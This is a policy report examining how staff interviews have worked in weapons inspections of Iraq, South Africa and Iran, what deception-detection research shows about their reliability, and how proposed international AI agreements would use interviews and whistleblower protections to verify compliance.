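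The state may object to a question it considers irrelevant to the inspection. If the head of the inspection team insists that the question is relevant, the team submits it to the state in writing for a reply. The team can record a refusal, and any explanation for it, in the part of its report that deals with the state's cooperation. This procedure gives inspectors grounds for complaint, but by then they have lost the chance to hear an unprepared answer from the chemist, and the government can write the reply instead.

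Other rules in the annex also favour the state. The state provides or arranges any interpreters, may observe everything the inspectors do, and can ask for copies of the information they gather about its facilities. Under guidance from India's National Authority CWC, government escorts are responsible for guiding the facility's staff during an inspection. The annex gives inspectors diplomatic immunity, but its general rules do not protect interviewees from their own government or employer.

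When investigating an alleged use of chemical weapons, inspectors may also interview eyewitnesses, medical staff and people who may have been exposed, under a separate part of the annex published by Acts Online. It is often easier to get useful information from these witnesses than from weapons staff, because many of the witnesses want to talk and inspectors can compare their accounts with medical evidence.

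IAEA safeguards agreements contain no equivalent right to interview individuals, and neither does the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extension that widens inspectors' access. Kelley says the protocol gives the IAEA more power to ask questions, but the state, rather than individuals, has to answer them. When ElBaradei asked Iran for access to individuals in 2005, he acknowledged that this went beyond the formal requirements of both documents.

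Inspectors do talk to staff. Dimitri Perricos, a former inspector quoted in VCDNP's *Understanding South Africa's Past Nuclear Weapons Programme*, argued that inspectors have to interview the relevant people as well as follow the paper trail. But inspectors depend on the state's consent. The IAEA can in theory demand a special inspection, but Kelley counts only two attempts, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. The agency prefers informal "transparency visits", which both sides can call voluntary.

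### Iran and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

Iran worked secretly on nuclear weapons in the late 1990s and early 2000s under the Amad Plan. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear activities in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). As with Iraq's calutrons, inspectors already had evidence of secret work when they began the interviews.

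Mohsen Fakhrizadeh had led Iran's weapons work. The IAEA asked to interview him about the Physics Research Centre, a military-linked institute he had once headed, and Iran refused. Iran did let the agency question another former head of the centre, a university professor, about equipment he had tried to buy. In 2010, Security Council resolution 1929 required Iran to give the IAEA access to any people, sites and documents it requested, but the agency still never interviewed Fakhrizadeh. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003.

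Attackers killed Fakhrizadeh near Tehran in November 2020, and Iran blamed Israel. Between January 2010 and January 2012, other attacks had killed four Iranian scientists and engineers and wounded a fifth, Fereydoun Abbasi. Israeli air strikes in June 2025 killed Abbasi and other nuclear scientists.

After the killing in January 2012, Iranian diplomats said the attackers had probably used information from UN bodies, including the Security Council's sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with scientists. Iranian officials have since made similar accusations against the agency. The claim about the list has some support, because the Council's resolution 1747 of March 2007 publicly named Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi as people linked to the programme and stated that the IAEA had asked to interview Fakhrizadeh.

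But the killers did not necessarily rely on the public list. Israel had its own sources, and in 2018 its prime minister named Fakhrizadeh on television while presenting files taken from Iran's nuclear archive. A scientist's meeting with inspectors before his death is also weak evidence of a leak, since inspectors ask to meet important people and an enemy would look for the same ones. To prove a leak, Iran would have to show that information from an interview had reached the attackers.

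Inspectors never interviewed Fakhrizadeh, so an interview cannot have exposed him. But the IAEA's public request for one revealed that it considered him important. A verifier could reduce this danger by asking to meet whole teams and by keeping individual names out of its published reports. It would still have to give the names to the inspected government, and its own staff could leak them.

The killings also gave Iran a defensible reason to refuse interviews, whether or not it had anything to hide. By the end of 2025, the IAEA's access had become much worse. An Iranian law that took effect that July suspended cooperation with the agency and left decisions about any inspections to Iran's Supreme National Security Council. The two sides agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. The UN Security Council's old resolutions also came back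 into force in September, according to the European governments that triggered their return, so Iran again had a duty to give the IAEA access to people. Iran denied that the resolutions were back in force.

### How Iraq compares

| Case | Government's willingness | Legal basis for interviews | Main danger to the interviewee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Low, with late concessions | Security Council resolutions | Punishment by his own government |
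| South Africa, 1993 | High | Invitation | Prosecution over sanctions |
| Iran, 2005–2015 | Low | Iran's consent, then a Security Council resolution from 2010 | Assassination |

The government's willingness seems to have mattered most. South Africa gave inspectors the best access though it had the weakest legal obligation to do so, while Iran withheld its most important witness even after the Security Council had demanded access to people. But three countries are too few to separate the causes properly, and South Africa also had the best material evidence. Legal obligation still made some difference in Iraq, where inspectors got interviews partly because the government feared what the Council would do if it refused.

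A state's consent is also less stable than it appears when the state signs an agreement. By Kelley's account, Libya gave up its nuclear programme voluntarily after watching the invasion of Iraq, so fear was a large part of why it consented. Wasil and colleagues note that Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, then used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections. A government that willingly joins an AI agreement may feel differently five years later, when an inspector asks to see the engineer who ran a particular project. De Klerk's government had already dismantled its bombs when it invited questions about them, whereas an AI developer would be answering questions about work it was still doing and hoped to profit from.

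## How well can an interviewer tell that someone is lying?

Interviewers who judge by how a person looks and sounds detect lies only slightly better than chance, and experience hardly helps. They do much better when they already have reliable evidence and reveal it only after the person has committed to an account. But nearly all of this research used volunteers with little at stake, and an engineer prepared by her government or employer would probably be harder to catch.

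### Judging by manner

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the largest review of unaided judgement, combined 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, about 40 judges each assessed 16 statements by 16 different people, each just under a minute long. The judges had no equipment or training, and usually half of the statements were lies. On average, they classified 54 per cent of the statements correctly. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe people.

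Police officers, judges, auditors and others with relevant jobs were no better than other people at telling lies from truths in the 19 studies that gave both groups the same statements. Across the wider literature, they were a little more sceptical. But in studies where participants caught more of the lies, they also disbelieved more of the truths, so a suspicious inspector catches more liars mostly by doubting everyone more. There is also no good evidence that a few people are especially good at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo found that the best individual scores, about 75 per cent, were no higher than guessing would have produced among so many participants.

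People judging whether someone is lying also rely on the wrong cues. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) pooled 153 samples and found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect). A chemist who cannot remember how many drums he emptied twelve years ago will seem incompetent even if he is telling the truth.

Seeing a person speak adds little to an interviewer's ability to tell whether they are lying. Bond and DePaulo found that judges did about as well with a written transcript as with video and sound, and worse with silent video. In a more recent experiment, *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, participants judged four true and four false statements, and their accuracy did not differ significantly whether they watched, listened or read. They were better at recognising truths than lies. An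 inspector has to be in the room to ask follow-up questions, but a colleague who reads the transcript later can probably judge the answers about as well.

What people say can be a better clue to lying than how they say it. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* describes a game in which players could lie about results. On average they caught only 36 per cent of the lies, but the better players paid more attention to how unlikely a claim was.

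### Polygraphs and software

A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while someone answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, concluded that polygraphs had some value when examiners asked about a specific event, such as a crime, and the person had not trained to beat the test. It judged them much less useful for screening, in which an agency tests all its staff to find a few spies.

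Part of the problem is that screening questions have to be general, so it is less clear than in a criminal case which answer would be true. The National Research Council pointed out that someone who is asked "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may not know what counts. An AI engineer might have the same trouble if an inspector asked whether she had ever worked on an autonomous agent.

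The other problem is that spies are rare. The Council imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, including 20 serious security violators, and a test more accurate than real polygraphs are likely to be. If examiners set the test to catch 16 of the 20, it would also implicate about 1,600 innocent people. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) said that the government should not rely on polygraphs for this purpose. In October 2006, the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, issued a rule that required a specific cause for polygraph screening, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). The Council acknowledged that screening might deter some spies even if it caught very few.

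Software that analyses a person's words detects lies better than unaided human judges, at least on the data researchers have used. In one online experiment, *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, human judges were right 46 per cent of the time and an algorithm 67 per cent. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled results from 3,653 computer models and found an average accuracy of 74 per cent, close to what trained people achieve when they score transcripts by hand.

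That average probably overstates the accuracy an inspector could expect. Only about an eighth of the research reports used fully verifiable statements, and the most common task was spotting fake reviews. Accuracy fell by nearly five percentage points when models were tested on a different dataset from their training data, and some earlier studies found that it fell to chance when the subject changed. For offline experiments, which include face-to-face interviews, Loconte and colleagues estimated 62 per cent accuracy, but the margin of error included chance.

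Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods in this review. But the researchers had mostly prompted the models rather than trained them for the task, and the literature search ended in March 2025, so the result is weak evidence about newer systems. A better model might find cues that older ones missed, but it would still have trouble with a short, rehearsed denial, which may contain none.

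### Screening 300 people

Suppose a verifier interviews 300 employees, 10 of whom are lying about a covert project, and the interviewers are as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's judges. They would flag 47 per cent of the liars, or about 5 people, and 39 per cent of the truthful employees, or about 113 people. Only about 4 per cent of the flagged employees would be lying, compared with 3.3 per cent of everyone interviewed. The interviewers would believe the other 182 people, including 5 liars.

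These flags are barely useful even for deciding whose records to check. If the verifier chose 118 employees at random, the group would include about 4 liars on average, so the 300 interviews added about one more liar to the selection.

A method that was right 75 per cent of the time, for liars and truth-tellers alike, would be more useful. It would flag 7 or 8 liars and about 72 truthful people, whereas a random group of 80 would contain fewer than 3 liars. That would be a good reason to read the flagged people's records first, but not to accuse them, because more than 90 per cent would be innocent.

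Now suppose that the records check is a good one, exposing 80 per cent of liars and wrongly implicating 1 per cent of truthful people (these numbers are invented). Applied to the 80 flagged employees, it would leave about 6 liars and perhaps 1 innocent person under suspicion, which would give the verifier something close to a finding. The check works because a person's nervousness does not affect a payroll record or a computer log. A second interview would help less, since a person who seemed shifty in the first is likely to seem shifty again.

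The chance that a flagged person is actually lying also depends on whom the interviewers choose to question. The National Research Council calculated that someone who fails a moderately accurate test has an 81 per cent chance of being guilty if half the people examined are guilty, but only a 0.4 per cent chance if 1 in 1,000 is. An inspector who questions three managers because the electricity records of their data centre look wrong therefore has much more reason to trust a flag than one who works through the staff list. Interviewing the whole list may still be worthwhile, because one of many insiders might choose to tell the truth, but that would not depend on anyone's skill at spotting lies.

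### Holding back evidence

Police researchers have developed a method called the strategic use of evidence. The interviewer first gathers reliable information about what happened, then asks the person to describe events in their own words without revealing that evidence. She next asks questions that give the person a chance to mention or explain the evidence, and only then discloses it. A guilty person tends to avoid or deny the incriminating subject, and so contradicts evidence he does not know exists. An innocent person has less reason to avoid the subject.

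An interviewer can disclose evidence gradually. In an example from *Verbal Lie Detection*, the interviewer first says she has information that the suspect recently visited the central station. She works up to saying that cameras recorded him collecting a package from a locker there at a particular time. Someone inspecting an AI company could similarly ask what a data centre was doing in March, then mention that it seems to have been busy, and only later produce the electricity records.

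The psychologist Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested the method in Sweden in 2006, with new police recruits questioning mock suspects. Recruits who used it judged 85 per cent of the suspects correctly, compared with 56 per cent for those who relied on their own ideas about interviewing. The result is impressive, but it comes from one experiment with a simple staged event. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* is a better guide to the size of the effect, because it combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. It measures how much more consistent truth-tellers are than liars in four respects, giving the gap between the two groups in standard deviations (g). The last column converts g to a rough percentage of correct judgements, using a formula from Loconte and colleagues that assumes equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers.

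| What the interviewer compares | Gap between truth-tellers and liars (g) | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of one statement | 0.22 | 54% |
| One person's statements on different occasions | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by members of a group | 0.39 (not statistically significant) | 58% |
| A statement and independent evidence | 1.38 | 75% |

The gap between statements and evidence was particularly large when interviewers disclosed the evidence late or gradually. But liars were as consistent as truth-tellers from one interview to the next, so an inspector who hears the same denial in January and March learns very little from the repetition.

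*Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* warns that revealing too much too soon often produces unreliable statements and helps liars be convincing. Ekéus made this mistake when he suggested the number of biological warheads to Hussein Kamel.

The method has some serious limits. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* calls it by far the most promising technique for human interviewers, but counts only eight studies of it. The method takes a lot of labour and expertise, so it suits an investigation of one or a few suspects rather than a mass check. It also can't help a verifier who starts with no evidence, which may happen when a project is well hidden.

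The evidence must also be correct. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* reports that false evidence makes guilty suspects less likely to confess and is linked to false confessions by innocent ones. Those findings concern evidence that interviewers had made up, but an honest mistake could also do harm. If the IAEA had confronted Iraqi officials with the documents about uranium from Niger before discovering they were forged, a truthful denial would have looked like a lie.

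### Asking several people the same unexpected question

An interviewer without independent evidence can question several people separately and compare their answers. Colleagues who are lying will probably have agreed on the main story, so she asks about something they are unlikely to have rehearsed, such as who sat where at a meeting or how they heard that a test had failed. People who were not there have to invent an answer instead of trying to remember one, and their answers may not match.

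Comparing colleagues' accounts is a sensible idea, but the evidence for it is weak. In the table above, the gap for members of a group is too uncertain to show whether the comparison works at all. Honest colleagues also forget things and remember the same meeting differently.

Unexpected questions are part of a wider "cognitive" approach, which tries to make lying mentally harder. An earlier meta-analysis, cited by Loconte and colleagues, found this approach 71 per cent accurate, against 56 per cent for standard interviews. In *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy*, Mac Giolla and Luke (2020) looked specifically at human observers and found 60 per cent accuracy, which fell to 55 per cent after they corrected for bias in the published results. That estimate is uncertain enough that the true accuracy could be no better than chance. Observers who knew which cues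 to look for were 76 per cent accurate, compared with 52 per cent for the others. Training may therefore help a great deal, though Mac Giolla and Luke warn that the studies varied widely and that researchers had done little work on how liars might adapt.

In a University of Portsmouth thesis, *inconsistencies as cues to deception*, participants committed a mock crime and later answered spatial questions, for instance by marking things on a layout of a restaurant. Liars who knew in advance that such questions were coming gave more detail than truth-tellers, so an interviewer who took detail as a sign of honesty would have believed the wrong people. Even liars who had no warning were no less consistent than truth-tellers.

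### Coached, frightened and translated answers

Professionals can prepare much more thoroughly than volunteers in a mock crime. Bond and DePaulo found that judges did slightly worse with planned statements than with unplanned ones, but these experiments involved far less planning than a government could do in months of work on a cover story. Professionals can also lie about fewer things. About 64 per cent of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed dealt with fabrication, whereas real-life lies are more often mixed with true statements. Staff who were lying only about the site would have given excellent, consistent answers to unexpected questions about Iraq's centrifuges.

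Fear mainly makes honest people look more deceptive. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges believed 57 per cent of statements by people with no special incentive to be believed, and 53 per cent of statements by people who had one. The gap shrank to under two percentage points after adjustment for other differences between the studies, but it was larger in silent video, where the figures were 54 and 47 per cent. Motivated people looked more deceptive whether or not they were lying. Their incentives were far smaller than the threat of execution or even the loss of a career, and the National Research Council similarly noted that the stakes in polygraph experiments almost never resemble real ones. The Council found no good evidence for some polygraph examiners' claim that higher stakes would make the test more accurate.

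These experiments measure whether observers believe people, not how much a frightened person will disclose. The experimenter decides who lies, and volunteers don't need to protect their families by refusing to come or claiming not to remember. Cases such as Iraq are better evidence of how threats affect disclosure, despite their ambiguities.

Language is another weak point. About 82 per cent of the reports in Loconte and colleagues' review used English data, and they cite work in which some verbal signs of lying carried over from one subject to another only within the same language. An inspector working through an interpreter does not hear the person's own choice of words. The pauses and clumsy phrasing that translation adds may also make a competent engineer seem incompetent, and observers tend to mistake apparent incompetence for lying.

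Bond and DePaulo's review compared judges who took part in the conversation with judges who only watched. In controlled experiments, the judges who took part were more inclined to believe the speaker, but they were not significantly worse at telling lies from truths. A second inspector who watches in silence might therefore be more sceptical without being more accurate. The review did not test what happens when an official from the interviewee's own side sits in.

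A minder can make the interviewee nervous. He also hears which unexpected questions the inspectors ask and what evidence they hold, and he can tell the next person before her interview. Inspectors who have to accept a minder would do better to question several people at the same time in different rooms, and to save their best evidence for the last interview.

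## What do proposals for AI agreements ask of interviews with staff?

Several proposals for verifying an AI agreement would have inspectors interview AI staff. The proposals agree that interviews could start quickly, because they need no new technology, but differ on how much the interviews would reveal. Only one proposal describes a meeting with staff in any detail, and some of its rules for protecting company secrets would make the questioning less effective.

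### Why include interviews at all?

Some of the proposed agreements would ban certain research as well as large training runs, and research is much easier to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The draft would require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to sit in a monitored facility. (The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than 8 H100s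 provide. Someone could run experiments of that size on unmonitored chips, and the only evidence might be their notes and what they and their colleagues remember.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the think tank RAND, addresses a different problem, how to check rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. It lists six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The paper distinguishes whistleblowers, who reveal a violation on purpose, from interviewees, who may reveal one by accident, for example through inconsistent answers.

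Interviews could also make the technical layers harder to defeat. A state that wanted to bypass a chip's security features would need people to find a flaw in the hardware, tamper with chips or slip an altered design into a factory. Any of those people might reveal the plan in an interview.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes interviews in inspections of AI developers, alongside audits of documents and possibly reviews of code. It also suggests semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but can follow up on answers, as a way to keep in regular contact with potential whistleblowers. A determined government might block employees from getting in touch by any other means. However, the paper lists whistleblowing among the methods that need little or no access from the suspected state, and regular meetings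 with its engineers would need a lot.

### What do the authors think interviews are worth?

Scher and Thiergart (2024) are the most optimistic about interviews. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, they think that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. They particularly value the flexibility of these methods, because an inspector can ask whether a company is keeping a loosely worded safety commitment, which no sensor can measure. They rate the feasibility of interviews as "High" and estimate that setting them up would take less than a year.

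The "high" rating means only that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. It does not measure whether the interviews would find anything. It also assumes political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their ratings. Governments that badly want interviews can arrange them within a year. In Iraq, the first formal interview took place less than seven weeks after the Council adopted resolution 1441.

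Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective interviews would be, because that depends on whether people involved in a violation can lie without getting caught. They also point out that a violator could limit the secret to a small group of well-vetted people and watch them closely. AI systems may also take over much of the engineering, which would leave fewer people to question. Companies would probably still need managers, and staff to build and maintain data centres.

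Scher ranks eight measures against covert projects by priority, based on an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. Interviews come fourth, below whistleblowers and two kinds of intelligence gathering and just above international search warrants. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective, and counts interviews among the measures that would be straightforward to implement.

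"Unclear" is the judgement that best fits the research on lie detection, because interviewers may have no independent evidence if a project is well hidden. The authors broadly agree that interviews are worth having, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they did not work separately. Scher is an author of all three MIRI documents, one of Wasil's co-authors later helped to write the draft agreement, and Wasil and colleagues credit Baker with the idea of regular in-person contact.

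### A visit to the verifier's office

Baker and colleagues describe the most detailed procedure. It appears in their appendix on whistleblowers, but they would ask interviewees similar questions, and a single visit could be used for both whistleblowing and interviews.

An employee whose government wants to silence her can't rely on encrypted messages, because there may be a camera behind her or spyware on her computer. The agreement would therefore require the inspected party to send relevant employees regularly to a building that the verifier guards, perhaps an office near their own. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could pick out the person who had something to report. This improves on the interviews in Baghdad, where a scientist who met inspectors alone had visibly chosen to do so.

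The inspected party might send the wrong people. To detect this, the verifier could look at publications and social media, test whether each person knows what someone in that job should know, and check whether the number of people is about normal for the work. Baker and colleagues add that an impostor, or someone who noticed that colleagues were missing, could report the deception. Staff might report missing colleagues, but a government that sent an impostor would presumably choose someone loyal. The verifier also could not interview everyone, since TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. It would have to concentrate on the most relevant ones.

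An employee who knows of no violation may still know something that contradicts her employer's declaration. In the simplest procedure, the company loads the relevant files from its declaration onto an ordinary computer, including training code and records of how it divided its computing power between projects. She reads the parts that concern her own work. Representatives of the company and the verifier watch, but neither can see her screen or keyboard. The verifier therefore knows she has read the declaration without learning what is in it, and the company's representative cannot see which passage made her stop. The verifier also takes a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, to confirm that the company has made the same claims elsewhere.

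Asking an engineer to look for mistakes in a declaration about her own work is probably the best idea in any of the proposals. She is good at spotting such mistakes, and nobody has to judge her manner. In Iraq, inspectors mostly compared declarations with papers and equipment themselves. The method only works if the engineer is willing to report what she finds, because an accomplice would confirm a false declaration.

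### Limits on the questions

Interviews could leak company secrets, so Baker and colleagues would limit questions to a narrow scope that both sides had agreed beforehand. Employees could describe a suspected violation in general terms and pass on information that would help an investigation, but they could hand over models, data or code only through technology that keeps the contents confidential. The two sides could also agree on what the verifier may ask or tell an employee, so that the company could find out from its staff if the verifier was pressing them for trade secrets.

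These rules would make it harder to catch liars, because they leave interviewers less room to hold back evidence or ask unexpected questions. A company that knows the permitted questions can rehearse its staff. The agreement could reduce this problem by fixing only the subjects and letting interviewers word the questions, but if the subjects are very narrow, few questions would be unexpected.

The company's right to ask about improper questions is more worrying. A manager who can ask an engineer whether the verifier wanted trade secrets can also ask what else the verifier asked. The engineer would go into the interview expecting to account for it afterwards, much like an Iraqi scientist who had to take a tape home. It might be safer to let employees complain to an independent office and forbid the company to debrief them, though the ban would be hard to enforce.

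Visits of equal length also have a drawback, since an interviewer who hears something odd cannot keep the person for another hour. But Baker and colleagues would let the verifier follow up on an ambiguous finding. It could ask the inspected party for clarification, then temporarily select more interviewees from the area under suspicion. In extreme cases it could demand that the company switch off its chips while it investigated.

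Companies also have to trust the interviewers, who learn things from the questions as well as the answers. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. For auditors who examine technical test results, they cite a more drastic idea from Harack and co-authors (2025) of physically isolating volunteers so that they cannot pass on what they have seen, though few good interviewers would accept such isolation.

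### The draft agreement's articles on researchers

The MIRI draft would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Examples include training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, methods for training on scattered chips outside monitored facilities, and better designs for AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. A Research Controls division would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring, and could change the definitions.

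Under Article IX of the draft, this division could check compliance by interviewing researchers who used to work on restricted topics or who now work in neighbouring areas. It could also monitor where these researchers work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

Two versions of the draft differ on who would ask the questions. In the version of *Article IX* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the treaty's agency, the ISIA, conducts the interviews. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China conduct them, and the Research Controls division coordinates them. The researcher's home state may also oversee the interview to make sure there is no misconduct.

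Scher and colleagues believe that both powers would insist on verification based on their own analysis, which may explain the difference. China would also worry more about an American official questioning a Chinese engineer than about an international inspector doing so. A right to oversee the interview might make the arrangement easier for China to accept, but the engineer would see the person sent to prevent misconduct as a minder.

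The number of interviews depends on how broadly "neighbouring areas" is defined. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Twenty interviewers who each saw one person every working day could interview 5,000 people in a year, but would need 14 years to interview 70,000.

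Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, interviewers try to find out whether someone did restricted research after the ban took effect. An honest researcher may not know the answer if her work was close to the boundary of what is restricted, and that boundary may have moved since she did it. Answering truthfully may also mean confessing to a crime, because each country must penalise banned research. Scher and colleagues also suggest that countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Iraqi weapons scientists became much less forthcoming once American officials talked of trials, and an AI researcher would have similar reasons to keep quiet.

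### Asylum for whistleblowers and their families

The draft has much stronger protections for whistleblowers. Article X protects anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation, as well as family members and close associates who help or are at risk. Countries must prevent retaliation, including dismissal, threats, imprisonment and restrictions on movement. Any non-disclosure agreement that would stop such a report is void. Countries must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their transit. Resolution 1441 let inspectors help families travel but did not guarantee anyone a place to live.

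An ordinary interviewee who truthfully says she knows of no violation might not qualify for protection, because she has given no information about one, yet her government may still wonder what she said in the interview. Someone who reveals a clue by accident is in a similar position. The ban on retaliation covers "civil or criminal actions", but the article does not settle whether a person who reports a project she worked on could still be tried for that work.

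The version by Scher and colleagues also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It requires the coalition's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. But it also requires that body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese project would be protected only if the first rule took priority. The website version has no duty to share everything, so the problem arises only where the two powers run their own verification. An explicit exception to that duty for whistleblowers' identities would solve it.

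Money is another incentive, though Scher and colleagues worry that paying whistleblowers might look like paying citizens to betray their own country. Baker and colleagues are more concerned about false accusations, and would pay only if the verifier could independently confirm the claim. The Iraq Survey Group's experience with reward-seekers supports this precaution.

### How the designs compare

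| Proposal | Who asks | Who answers | Where | About what | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | National or international inspectors | AI developers' staff | During inspections of developers | Unauthorised training or data centres | Job and legal protection for whistleblowers |
| Scher and Thiergart | International inspectors | Staff working on AI development | Neutral locations | A wide range of claims about AI development | Safety guarantees |
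| Baker and colleagues | The verifier, perhaps using third-country citizens | The most relevant staff of developers and suppliers | A building the verifier guards | The employer's declarations, within an agreed scope | Visits of equal length, a private screen, possible asylum |
| *Article IX*, website version | The treaty's agency | Researchers with past restricted work or work in adjacent areas | Not specified | Restricted research | Asylum for whistleblowers and families |
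| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | The same researchers | Not specified | Restricted research | Asylum as above, possible home-state oversight |
| Scher | Verification authorities | High-risk researchers and relevant officials | Not specified | Restricted research since the ban | Possible oversight by the researcher's country |

The proposed neutral location and private screen would protect an employee from her own side, while oversight by her home country would protect her, and that country's secrets, from the interviewers. An agreement could include both kinds of protection, but an interview overseen by the employee's government can't be fully private from that government. Scher offers home-country oversight as a guard against misconduct, which is sensible if the main risk is that a foreign interrogator bullies the employee. But he also proposes interviews as a way to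 find covert projects, and the most capable suspect he considers is a government. If the employee's government were running such a project, the overseer would work for the same government that was hiding it.

They also disagree about lie detectors. Scher would sponsor research into better ones and use them for extra screening. He accepts that research has not shown polygraphs to be reliable, but thinks that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues agree that a reliable lie detector would strengthen interviews, but decline to recommend developing one because governments could abuse it. With today's technology, screening a large staff this way would mostly lead investigators to pursue innocent people.

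### Do any of them cite Iraq?

Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for interviews, and Scher and colleagues cite the Additional Protocol on IAEA inspections. Scher and Thiergart say more generally that interviews have precedent, as do Baker and colleagues. None of these passages mentions Iraq. The closest reference is in Scher's separate discussion of intelligence gathering, where he cites a 2004 report by Britain's Committee of Privy Counsellors. This is probably Lord Butler's review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, which dealt at length with Iraq.

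The precedents cited in the proposals provide weaker interview powers than the proposals need. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires an official to be present, so it supports home-country oversight but not private interviews. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors may interview operators on visits under the Additional Protocol, but the protocol doesn't give the IAEA the right to question a particular person. Resolution 1441 is a much closer precedent for holding interviews in neutral locations and without officials present.

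The draft's list of precedents for asylum has a similar gap. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 law that let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. They do not mention the Iraq Scientists Immigration Act, which the US Senate passed in 2002 for almost exactly the purpose they have in mind.

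### Surveillance and abuse

All of these authors acknowledge that verification could do harm. Wasil and colleagues warn that states may see inspections as an intrusion on privacy and sovereignty. They think states' willingness to accept inspections will depend on how tense relations are and how much the states fear AI. Baker and colleagues worry that verification without restraint could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit it to very large computing projects, use technology that hides confidential material from inspectors, and require several parties to approve any enforcement. The first limit helps staff most, because it exempts people who work only on small projects.

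A ban on research cannot have that limit, because much of the research needs few chips. Scher accepts that governments could misuse his measures for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. He says some, such as whistleblower programmes, carry little risk, while others would need extremely careful design, which he leaves to future work. That is a fair answer for a survey of 28 mechanisms, but it gives researchers no particular reason to feel safe in an interview. He also lists interviews with researchers "and those close to them" as a method of gathering human intelligence. If inspectors and spies both ask for interviews, researchers may have trouble telling them apart.

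Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement could lead to leaks of sensitive information and create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think that risk would be lower than it is now. They argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse. This argument depends on their view that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could plausibly cause human extinction. Someone who thinks that very unlikely would see little reason to let two governments question thousands of scientists about their work.

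The website version of *Article IX* includes monitoring of researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their employment. A file of leading AI researchers and their movements would be dangerous if it leaked. Scientists in Iran's nuclear programme have been killed in targeted attacks. The version by Scher and colleagues includes monitoring only of employment, which is enough to notice when several experts leave their jobs at the same time and do not turn up at another employer.

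## Who could make AI staff answer, and who would sit beside them?

American courts and agencies can already order the staff of AI companies to testify, though a witness who might incriminate herself can refuse unless she gets immunity. An international inspector would need each country to pass a law granting the same power. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI let officials examine a company's models in depth but do not provide for interviews with its staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work in their offices, but OpenAI largely decides which employees its evaluators may talk to.

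### A duty to send staff and a duty to answer

Resolution 1441 put its duties on Iraq, not on individual scientists. If an AI agreement likewise put duties only on companies, an engineer could attend an interview and refuse every question, and her company could still claim to have cooperated. To prevent this, a law would have to require her to answer and penalize her if she refused.

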